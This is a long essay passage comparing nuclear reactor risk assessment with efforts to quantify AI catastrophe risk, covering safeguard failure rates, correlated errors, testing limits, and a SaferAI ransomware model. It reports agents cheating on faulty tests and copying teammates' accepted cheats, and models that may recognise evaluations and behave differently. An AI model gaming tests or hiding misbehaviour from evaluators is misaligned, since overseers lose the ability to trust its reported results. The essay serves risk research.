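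If the NRC decided by numerical limits alone, it could let a plant remove a whole layer of protection. Suppose analysts calculate a core-damage frequency of 10^-6 for a plant. Even without a containment, large early releases could not happen more often than core damage, so their frequency would be at most a tenth of the limit. Removing the containment would increase that frequency by at most 10^-6, which is just within the range the NRC will consider. TEPCO had calculated about 10^-6 for Fukushima Daiichi before the 2011 accident. The NRC therefore requires a reasonable balance among the layers, whatever the calculated frequency. It also discourages owners from relying too much on inspections and procedures to make up for weaker equipment.

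Apostolakis wrote that regulators never decide on assessment results alone, and he called their decisions "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based." This was sensible because the method had gaps. In 2003, assessments did not handle errors of commission well and left out a plant's safety culture altogether. Analysts had also declined to assign failure rates to software, because the available models rested on dubious assumptions. Engineers instead protected plants against software faults with extensive testing and systems of different designs.

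Regulators also do not review every PRA in detail. According to the National Research Council, American rules as of 2014 did not require a PRA for existing plants, though every plant had one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviewed a PRA in detail only when the owner submitted it to support a change, so it might never review in detail the PRA of an owner who never asked for one. The agency has its own risk model of each plant, which it compares with the owner's.

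### Why changes are easier to judge than totals

Many errors in a calculated total disappear when analysts compare a plant before and after a change. In the earlier example of a small leak, most melts came from operators who failed to switch the pumps to recirculation. Suppose the owner wants to test the valve on the water tank less often, and the valve will then stick twice in 1,000 attempts instead of once:

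| Chance that operators fail to switch the pumps | Melts per reactor-year before | Melts per reactor-year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 6.1 × 10^-6 | 7.1 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| 1 in 40 | 26.1 × 10^-6 | 27.0 × 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |

If the analysts have underestimated the operators' error rate fivefold, their total is more than four times too low, but the increase is still about 10^-6. Missing a sequence entirely doesn't alter the increase either, as long as the change does not affect that sequence. But an error in a factor that the change multiplies does alter it. If small leaks are ten times as common as the analysts think, the increase is ten times as large.

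A ranking can also be right when the probabilities behind it are far off, because multiplying every sequence's probability by the same factor leaves the order unchanged. Apostolakis described an assessment of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units. Engineers using a traditional method had listed 313 ways the units could fail and marked 106 as critical. In the assessment, 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the risk of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of them were not among the 106. NASA could have acted on the list of 20 even if every probability in it had been three times too high.

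But rankings fail when analysts leave out something that affects some sequences much more than others. In the leak example, failure to switch to recirculation causes 82% of melts. If operators also turn off the pumps by mistake in one leak out of 20, as in the variation based on Three Mile Island, that share falls to about 8%. An engineer who trusted the original ranking would have worked on the switch to recirculation, even though the pump error causes most of the melts.

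Defense in depth is most useful when a risk model omits a hazard. For example, moving two sets of cables closer together looks harmless in a model that leaves out fires. A reviewer who insists on keeping systems apart would object without knowing how often fires occur.

### The 2026 licensing rules

Regulatory Guide 1.174 is for water-cooled reactors, which have thousands of reactor-years of operating experience. In 2026 the NRC gave risk calculations a larger role in licensing new designs, most of which have little or no operating experience. Congress had ordered a new licensing framework in 2019, and the NRC completed it, as Part 53, in March 2026, more than a year ahead of the deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Part 53 took effect on April 29 as an optional alternative to the older rules. Nuclear Engineering International reports that designers can use risk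 analyses to determine their safety and security requirements, and that NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less.

In July the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes it as perhaps the agency's most consequential in a generation. Another new rule lets applicants support a commercial design by showing that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already authorized a demonstration reactor. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" designs. *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) links this change to the licensing deadlines in a presidential order of May 2025.

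Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute before these rules were final, argued that AI companies' demand for electricity was pushing governments to give up established safety standards without tested replacements, and that the NRC was losing its independence. They particularly wanted to keep the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable. The final Part 53 left out a requirement based on that principle. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear*, the NRC answered that a reference to its general radiation rules was enough.

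That dispute is mostly about routine radiation doses, but the objection about independence also matters for accident frequencies. A new design has no accident record or precursors of its own, so independent review is one of the few checks on its calculated frequency. Apostolakis thought nobody should use a risk assessment for decisions without one. The advisory committee's continued review of novel designs, where the calculations are least tested, partly meets the objection. How much it helps will depend on which designs count as novel and whether the deadlines leave enough time, which reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study's draft did not have.

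### Are rough odds good enough?

Some philosophers think that people without reliable odds should stop weighing odds and choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad, a rule called maximin. As a general rule, maximin is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi objected that it would require a New Yorker to turn down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash.

John Rawls defended maximin only for unusual situations. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Rawls named three features that make maximin reasonable:

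- Knowledge of likelihoods is "impossible, or at best extremely insecure".
- The person choosing cares very little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner adapted these conditions to environmental threats such as climate change and added that the threats must be realistic. Otherwise, people would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine. But deciding that a threat is realistic involves a rough judgment of its likelihood, like the one the AEC's reviewers made when they called an accident credible.

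Whether an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten meets Rawls's first condition depends on the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor is worth $200 million a year more than the alternative and that core damage would cost $200 billion. The reactor is worth having if its core-damage frequency is below

$200 million / $200 billion = 10^-3 per reactor-year

If analysts are sure that the frequency lies between 10^-5 and 10^-4, they don't need to know where in that range it falls, because the decision would be the same. The estimate is rough but good enough, and regulators have no reason to ignore it. If the range runs from 10^-5 to 10^-2, the decision would be different at the two ends, so regulators can't decide by the estimate alone.

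A cautious person could then assume the highest likelihood in the range, which is less extreme than assuming that the accident will happen. At 10^-2, the expected loss is $2 billion a year, so this person would reject the reactor. Aven and Zio (2011) discuss formal methods of this kind, including imprecise probability, in which analysts give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. Lewis's panel had also preferred bounds where nobody could defend a single number.

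A defender of precaution can answer that the bounds are insecure too, because they cover only the causes that analysts have included. TEPCO's calculation, for example, had left out tsunamis. Analysts can always express their ignorance as a degree of belief, but Rawls's first condition asks whether a probability is reliable enough to act on. If stating a probability were enough, the condition could never be met, because anybody can state a probability for anything.

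But maximin needs a complete list too. Finding the option with the least bad worst outcome requires knowing the worst outcome of every option, including not building reactors. When critics rejected reactors because the accident lists were incomplete, Kaplan and Garrick replied that an analysis of any alternative has the same limitation. For example, few people who compared reactors with coal plants in the 1960s counted climate change, Gardiner's own example, among the dangers of coal.

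The operating record also puts an upper limit on accident frequency without relying on anyone's list of accidents. In 1975 that limit was 1.5% per reactor-year, far above the break-even point in the example. The record now covers 21,000 reactor-years and puts the worldwide historical average below about 4 × 10^-4 per reactor-year, which is under the break-even point. So the odds of a reactor accident could have been too insecure to use in 1975 but good enough for some decisions today. For a new design, or for a claim of 10^-7, Rawls's first condition may still hold.

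His second condition is harder to meet, because people do care about having more electricity. Maximin might therefore be the wrong rule for reactors even if nobody knew the odds.

The NRC's practice falls between the two positions. A plant must withstand every design-basis accident regardless of its probability, which resembles applying maximin to a short list of accidents. For small changes, the NRC weighs calculated probabilities but keeps the layers of defense in case the calculation is wrong. This approach protects people against some accidents of unknown probability while still allowing the reactor to operate.

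Neither Rawls's conditions nor the calculated odds determine how much defense is enough. The NRC's commissioners told the agency in 2016 not to develop formal criteria for this. The industry's Nuclear Energy Institute reminded the NRC of that direction when it commented on the latest revision of the guide, and feared that even a list of factors to consider would be too prescriptive. The NRC kept a list of seven factors but set no numerical standard for any of them, so its staff still have to judge whether a plant has enough protection against accidents that nobody has foreseen.

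## What would a probability of AI catastrophe have to be built from?

American regulators can use a calculated core-damage frequency because they and the plants' owners agree on what goes into it. The calculation needs an end state, a unit of exposure, a list of initiating events, the barriers between those events and the end state, a failure rate for each barrier, and a measure of how often barriers fail together. A calculation for AI would need the same six elements, but they differ between misuse, in which people use an AI system to do harm, and loss of control, in which the system itself acts against people's wishes and they cannot stop it.

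| Element | Reactor | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| End state | Core damage | An attack that kills more than a stated number of people | An AI system that nobody can correct or shut down |
| Unit of exposure | Reactor-year | Serious attempt, or calendar year | Task done without supervision, or calendar year |
| Initiating event | Broken pipe, loss of outside power | Someone plans an attack and turns to an AI system | A system starts to pursue an aim that nobody gave it |
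| Barriers | Emergency cooling, containment | Refusals, monitoring of users, control of dangerous materials | Training, monitoring of the system, limits on its access |
| Failure rates | Component records and event reports | Tests by hired attackers | Tests in artificial situations |
| Dependence | Common-cause failures in event reports | Tricks that work on several safeguards | Flaws that a system shares with the models monitoring it |

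Core damage is a convenient end state because engineers can tell whether it has happened and it comes before any harm to the public. AI has no agreed equivalent. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, concerns risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published an essay in which a former ExxonMobil engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome. Extinction would kill more than 100 million times as many people as the 50 in SB 53's threshold, so a "probability of AI catastrophe" means little without a stated end state.

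An estimate of misuse risk also needs a baseline. A reactor accident cannot happen without a reactor, but people can carry out cyberattacks without AI, so analysts have to estimate how much risk AI adds. Jackson and colleagues expect this to get harder as attackers come to use AI routinely, because few unaided attacks will be left for comparison.

The reactor-year suits plants that run continuously and resemble one another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discussed several alternatives, including failures per hour for equipment that is always in control and failures per demand for a safeguard that acts only in an emergency. Failures per demand fits safeguards against AI misuse, with each attempted misuse counted as a demand. For the risk as a whole, MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* recommends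 a period of one year, the usual choice in industry.

Hours of operation are a misleading unit when many copies of a model run at once. One flaw could affect every copy in the same hour, so a million copy-hours are not a million independent trials, just as the three meltdowns at Fukushima were one piece of evidence about tsunamis, not three. Counting in calendar years avoids this problem, but AI may be much more dangerous in one year than it was the year before. If the annual risk starts at 0.1% and doubles every year, the total risk over five years is about 3%, compared with about 0.5% if it stays at 0.1%.

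### Failures that nobody has listed

Rasmussen's team could not prove that its list of accident sequences was complete, but it knew that any sequence it had missed would also have to overheat the fuel. Even the Fukushima tsunami, which TEPCO had left out of its analysis, did its damage by stopping the cooling.

Jackson and colleagues argue that engineers can specify and bound the ways a nuclear plant fails, but that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI. The same model may write software, advise a chemist and run a company's accounts, and a disaster in one role may have nothing in common with a disaster in another. For cyberattacks, analysts can at least start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. There is no equivalent for biological weapons or for loss of control. The workshop's participants thought that many current estimates were lower bounds because they covered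 only some of the scenarios. Analysts can use a lower bound to help rank dangers, but not to show that the total risk is below a limit.

Some kinds of misuse do have a bottleneck like the loss of cooling in a reactor. Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs equipment and materials, whatever an AI system tells them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends controls outside the AI model as one layer of defense. An analyst could estimate how well such controls work without listing every way a model might help.

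Statisticians can also estimate how much a list is missing. Biologists have the same problem when they want to know how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. The standard answer, the Good-Turing estimate, is

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If 1,000 observations include 50 kinds that turned up only once, the chance that the next observation will be a new kind is about 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a related method that gives an upper bound on this chance, which a developer can check after every test. The researchers tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI programming agents, in which they distinguished 538 kinds of failure. They needed an average of 3,045 sessions to certify with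 95% confidence that fewer than one session in ten would show a new kind.

That is useful for finding common bugs but far from ruling out a catastrophe. By the 3/T rule, lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million consecutive sessions with nothing new. The sessions would also have to resemble later use, and ordinary programmers seldom attempt an attack. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for how much harm a failure does, and that sampling cannot bound the expected harm from failures that are too rare to detect and have no upper limit on their severity.

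### Three safeguards that each miss 1%

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse an AI system, and that each attempt has to get past three safeguards. The model itself may refuse, a second model reads the conversation, and a third looks for suspicious patterns in the user's account. Each safeguard misses 1% of attempts. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss is

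0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-6

and one attempt gets through every 1,000 years. Now suppose that one miss in ten has a cause that defeats all three safeguards. By the beta-factor formula, the chance becomes

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 10^-3

and one attempt gets through every year. A developer who tested the safeguards separately would see no difference between the two cases, because each safeguard still misses 1%.

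Safeguards can fail together even if they have no flaw in common. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that when one program fails on some input, the input is probably a difficult one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Suppose that 2% of attempts are hard to recognize, and that each safeguard misses half of these and none of the others. Each again misses 1% overall, but the chance that all three miss is

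0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.0025

or two or three successful attempts a year.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether different versions of an ordinary software program fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

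AI safeguards are likely to be worse in this respect. Two pumps of the same make wear out at different times, but two copies of an AI model have the same flaws. (Their answers can still differ, because a model's output is partly random.) Models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

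*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. Upgrading the models could therefore weaken a set of safeguards. If an upgrade halves each safeguard's miss rate to 0.5% but raises the share of misses with a common cause from 10% to 30%, the chance that all three miss rises from 0.1% to 0.15%.

The methods that developers use to make models safe may also fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven such methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a sudden jump in what models can do. Training on ratings from people, on ratings from other models, and on guidance from weaker supervisors all take few resources to add to current models, but five of the seven conditions could make all three fail. Dung and Mai based these judgments on argument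 rather than experiments and called them exploratory.

Their analysis also suggests that the best response is to choose safeguards that fail for different reasons and to measure the dependence that remains. They found that two other methods, structured debate between models and direct adjustment of a model's internal representations, shared only one clear weakness. To measure dependence, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a fraction of the cases in which at least one is wrong. This fraction resembles a beta factor, and researchers can calculate it from ordinary test results.

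Reactor engineers eventually measured dependence too, using event reports of cases in which every backup pump failed at once. They could do this only because such failures were fairly common. In Butler and Finelli's example of what happens when joint failures are rare, each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An engineer might then assume that the versions fail independently and calculate a rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour for three versions, which is over 300 times too low.

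### Cheating that spreads between agents

Unlike pumps, AI agents can read one another's work, which adds another source of dependence. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments from November 2026 with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could act honestly by failing that test or reporting the fault, or cheat by passing it in a way the instructions forbade.

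Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of members' work, 94% of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If the first of three agents cheats 7% of the time, and the next two copy an accepted cheat 94% of the time, the chance that all three cheat is

0.07 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 6%

or about 180 times the 0.034% that independence would give.

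Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A single sentence could also be a common cause. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence.

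Claude Opus 5.5, however, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. All the tasks involved programming, and the agents were doing work rather than guarding against a catastrophe. The reviewer did have a guarding role and performed it almost perfectly. The experiments therefore do not give a beta factor for AI safeguards, but they show that a failure rate measured on an agent working alone can be badly wrong for the same agent in a group.

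### How much testing would a tiny failure rate take?

A few hundred tests are enough to show that a safeguard misses about 1% of attempts. Much lower rates are much harder to show, as aviation engineers found when computers took over control of aircraft. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. But the requirement excluded software faults. Nobody knew how to show that software met it, so certifiers relied on good programming practice instead.

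Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long a demonstration would take. Suppose that a program may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. If its failure rate λ is constant,

1 − e^(−10λ) = 10^-9, so λ ≈ 10^-10 per hour

and the program fails on average once in 10^10 hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy of the program, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. One failure would still give only a rough estimate of the rate.

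Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should conclude if a program never fails during testing. If this person starts with no idea of the failure rate, then after t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000, and it would take a billion hours without failure to give an even chance of another billion. Anyone who wants to draw a much stronger conclusion must have strong beliefs before the test. For example, someone who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that a program has an even chance of running for a million more without failure must have been almost that confident in it beforehand.

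Fixing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. The common faults appear first, and each later one takes longer to find and matters less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

These results are less discouraging for AI safeguards than for aircraft. With 1,000 attempts a year, a goal of one success in 10,000 years means that the safeguards may miss one attempt in ten million. (*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares choosing such a goal to setting a speed limit, which is a public decision about how much risk is tolerable.) By the 3/T rule, testing whether they meet this goal requires 30 million attempts without a success. At one minute each, these would take 57 years on one copy of the system but only three weeks on 1,000 copies. Butler and Finelli recognized the same exception for systems that receive inputs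 rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing would take 16 days.

But someone has to decide whether each of the 30 million tests ended in a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted after 20 years that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so confidence depended more on whether the test equipment and its verdicts were correct. For AI, the judge would probably be another model, and if it missed the same problems as the safeguards, it would count those failures as successes. The tests also have to be as varied as real attempts, since 30 million variations on 300 ideas mostly test those 300 ideas.

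Defenders of quantification accept that it has limits but still find the numbers useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some meaningful cases, and that they miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Littlewood and Strigini never proposed a fixed limit for all software. They thought one advantage of using probability was that it can reveal how little reason there is for confidence.

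The arithmetic can be harsh, though. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied how to make cautious claims from an expert's incomplete confidence. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a safeguard fails at most once in 10,000 demands. In the worst case consistent with this, the safeguard fails exactly that often if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong:

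0.99 × 10^-4 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01

The cautious estimate is therefore one failure in 100, and almost all of it comes from the expert's 1% of doubt.

Nuclear engineers had a milder form of the problem because they could avoid relying on software alone. British guidelines drafted in 1991 barred them from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The protection system at the Sizewell B plant had to fail no more than once in ten million demands. A designer could meet such a requirement by adding a separate system that fails once in 1,000 demands, provided that the two fail independently. Developers could use the same approach for AI wherever a barrier that involves no AI can provide part of the protection.

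### When the model changes

A reactor runs for decades, so its operating record stays relevant. But an AI developer may replace a model before the model has much of an operating record, leaving test results for a system that is no longer in use.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how far a record of good products supports the next one. If a developer's method has succeeded n times out of n, and one starts with no opinion about how reliable the method is, the chance that it succeeds again is

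(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After ten successes, this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. Suppose that the safeguards on ten successive models each missed only one attempt in a million, and that if those on the eleventh fall short, they miss one in 100. Before anyone tests the eleventh model, its estimated miss rate is about

(1/12) × 0.01 ≈ 8 × 10^-4

or 800 times the rate for its predecessors. The formula also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no good measure of similarity between programs, and a model that can do things its predecessors could not is dissimilar in the way that matters most here.

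Engineers in other industries deal with this by changing one small part at a time and letting each version run long enough to build a record. AI developers could do the same, but it would slow them down. They can also repeat an entire set of tests on a new model before releasing it, an advantage over reactor designers, who can't run a new design for 1,000 reactor-years in advance.

### When the thing being tested responds

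A pump works the same way whether or not it is being tested, and a pipe break is not aimed at the weakest part of the plant, but people attacking an AI system look for its weak points. In the example above, 2% of attempts were hard for the safeguards to recognize, and 0.25% of all attempts got through. If an attacker learns which attempts are hard and makes only those, 0.5³, or 12.5%, of the attempts get through. The success rate rises 50-fold with the same safeguards.

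Jackson and colleagues describe most current risk models as snapshots of one attack against one set of defenses, but attackers and defenders keep adapting. A model could include this adaptation, but it would need many more uncertain numbers. The alternative is to use simple models and revise them often. Testers can also imitate determined attackers instead of typical users, which gives a miss rate for the cases that matter most. That rate is valid only until attackers find something the testers did not.

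An AI system might also respond to being tested. Jackson and colleagues worry that models may recognize an evaluation and behave differently in it. If so, more tests of the same kind would not help, because they would all measure behavior under test. MIRI's essay relates this to an engineering distinction between evident failures, such as a flat tire on a moving car, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Training a model to pass a test for bad behavior may only hide the behavior from the test instead of removing it.

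The most promising answer is to make tests hard to tell from real use. Li and colleagues cite work in which developers estimate how often a new model will misbehave by running it on real users' conversations. This brings testing closer to real use for ordinary requests, but it helps less with loss of control, where the worst situations may be ones that no user has yet created.

The nuclear industry never solved its own version of this problem. The Reactor Safety Study and the precursor program both left out sabotage. Reactor analysts could exclude deliberate attacks and still cover most of their subject. AI misuse, by contrast, consists entirely of deliberate acts, and in loss of control the AI system itself may be the adversary.

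### An event that can happen only once

A core-damage frequency describes an event that could happen repeatedly across many plants, whereas human extinction could happen only once and would leave nobody to record it. Even a lesser catastrophe might come from a single step that nobody can repeat under the same conditions, such as the first release of a system far more capable than people. MIRI observes in its essay that engineers have no results from earlier attempts to build such a machine.

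Experience so far barely limits the probability either. Four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT without an extinction-scale AI catastrophe, so the 3/T rule gives an upper bound of three catastrophes every four years. Survivors could not have observed an extinction anyway, which is the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the argument about the particle collider.

Defenders of quantification reply that Kaplan and Garrick's definition of probability as a degree of belief applies to single events, so the number can have a clear meaning without a frequency. They also argue that a unique event can consist of ordinary steps. No two reactor accidents are alike, but the Reactor Safety Study estimated their probability from pump failures, valve failures and human mistakes, all of which had occurred many times. Attempts to misuse AI and failures of its safeguards also happen repeatedly,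 so analysts can measure how often they occur even if no catastrophe has ever followed.

An analyst might measure some parts of the chain, such as how often an AI system pursues an unintended aim and how often monitoring detects it. But there is no series of past cases from which to estimate what a highly capable system would do after every barrier had failed. Reactor analysts had a similar gap in their data about what follows a core melt. They filled it with expert elicitation, but their experts could draw on well-understood physics and chemistry.

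A good theory can make up for having no past cases. During the Second World War, some scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. According to MIRI, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was higher than three in a million. Nobody could test this by experiment, but the physicists understood the reactions well enough to calculate the answer. For an AI system more capable than people, a similar estimate depends largely on arguments about how intelligent minds behave, and experts disagree widely about those arguments.

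## How far have calculations of AI risk got?

The most detailed published calculation of AI risk covers nine kinds of cyberattack and measures risk in dollars of damage per year. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and they do not estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Other researchers have tried to cover more dangers with rougher numbers, or to measure one part of the problem more exactly.

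### Bands instead of failure rates

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts with a part of the reactor method that does not carry over to AI, which is calculating how often a system will fail from the failure rates of its parts. Engineers can do this for a power grid, using the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts with failure rates of their own, and the model may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

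Their assessors begin by listing the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm could follow from the system's competence or incompetence. They trace each pathway forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the features that would make it possible, much as reactor analysts use event trees and fault trees.

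They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands that span powers of ten, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give the formula that Wisakanto's team suggests for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

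Suppose, for illustration, that assessors put the first factor between 0.1 and 1, the second between 0.01 and 0.1, and the third between 0.001 and 0.01. The product then lies between 10^-6 and 10^-3, a 1,000-fold range. If each band is a 90% range and the errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, as in the Reactor Safety Study, and the 90% range for the product is about 54-fold.

If assessors put the yearly chance of a disaster between one in a million and one in 1,000, decades without a disaster would not show whether they were right. Their written assumptions are more useful than the range, because two assessors who disagree can find the step where their reasoning differs.

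### A ransomware attack, step by step

Murray's team, at the research organization SaferAI, wanted finer numbers. Murray and colleagues proceed in six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method.
2. Break each scenario into factors that someone could estimate.
3. Estimate the yearly harm without AI, called the baseline.
4. Choose measures of AI ability, such as test scores, that bear on those factors.
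5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score.
6. Fit a distribution to each answer and combine them in a Monte Carlo simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this to nine scenarios, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a state. For each scenario they multiply four factors:

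yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

One scenario concerns ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand money to unlock them. The criminals in this scenario work in groups of about ten, attack companies with 75 to 250 employees, and also steal data that they threaten to publish. No register of such groups exists, so the researchers assumed there were 700 ransomware crews, 200 of them with about ten members. They estimated that 80 of those 200 attack companies of this size, that 32 of the 80 both lock and steal data, and that about ten of the 32 break in through flaws in software exposed to the internet. Their range for that last number was one to 40 groups.

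They assumed that each group makes 200 attempts a year, and that an attempt succeeds only if nine steps all work:

| Step | Most likely chance of success |
|---|---|
| Break in through exposed software | 60% |
| Run their own code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Find the valuable systems and data | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather the data | 90% |
| Keep control from outside | 90% |
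| Send the data out | 85% |
| Lock the files | 80% |

Multiplying these gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery, so the baseline is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers checked part of this against real payments. Their figures put the ten groups' ransom income at about $21 million a year. The groups have about 100 members out of an estimated 3,000 ransomware criminals, so if the others earn as much per person, the total is about $600 million. Victims worldwide paid $813 million in 2024. The two totals are reasonably close, although the number of criminals is a guess.

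The model fits less well with court cases and other records, which suggested three or four successful attacks per criminal per year, or about 35 for a group of ten. The model's 200 attempts at a 6.4% success rate give only about 13.

### Adding AI to the calculation

The baseline draws on records of real crimes, but the effect of AI is estimated from expert opinion. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They asked the experts to imagine attackers with an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty in two 40-task tests of hacking skill. For each factor, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

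The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers therefore had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The model also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, which led to these yearly losses:

| AI system available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
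|---|---|---|---|
| The best of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| One that solves every task in both tests | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The baseline of $102 million is a product of most likely values, whereas the figures in the table come from a simulation of whole distributions. The peak of a lopsided distribution can be far from that product, so the $103 million does not show that AI in 2025 made no difference. The top row is also out of date, because AI has improved a great deal since 2025.

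In the top row, the 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th, an uncertainty of a factor of 14 in either direction. Rasmussen's team claimed a factor of 5 for reactors.

The human experts gave higher estimates of risk than the simulated ones. The two groups' estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans therefore expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. There are no outcomes yet that could show which group was closer. Some of the humans' answers were also odd. One expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for test problems of every difficulty.

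In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated average harm fell when attackers had the AI of 2025, partly because of the estimation procedure. The simulated experts thought that these tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. A narrower range cuts off the worst outcomes and so lowers the average, even if the best guess stays the same. The mean core-melt frequency depended on the error bounds for the same reason.

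Murray and colleagues also leave out improvements in victims' defenses and every safeguard on the AI system. They assume that attackers can use all of the system's dangerous abilities, because determined people could still get around developers' restrictions. The Brookhaven scientists similarly assumed in the 1960s that a reactor's safety equipment had failed. An analyst could add the chance that the AI system's safeguards fail as a fifth factor, but would have to estimate it.

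Entirely new kinds of attack are a harder problem. Their baseline is zero, and multiplying zero by any effect of AI still gives zero.

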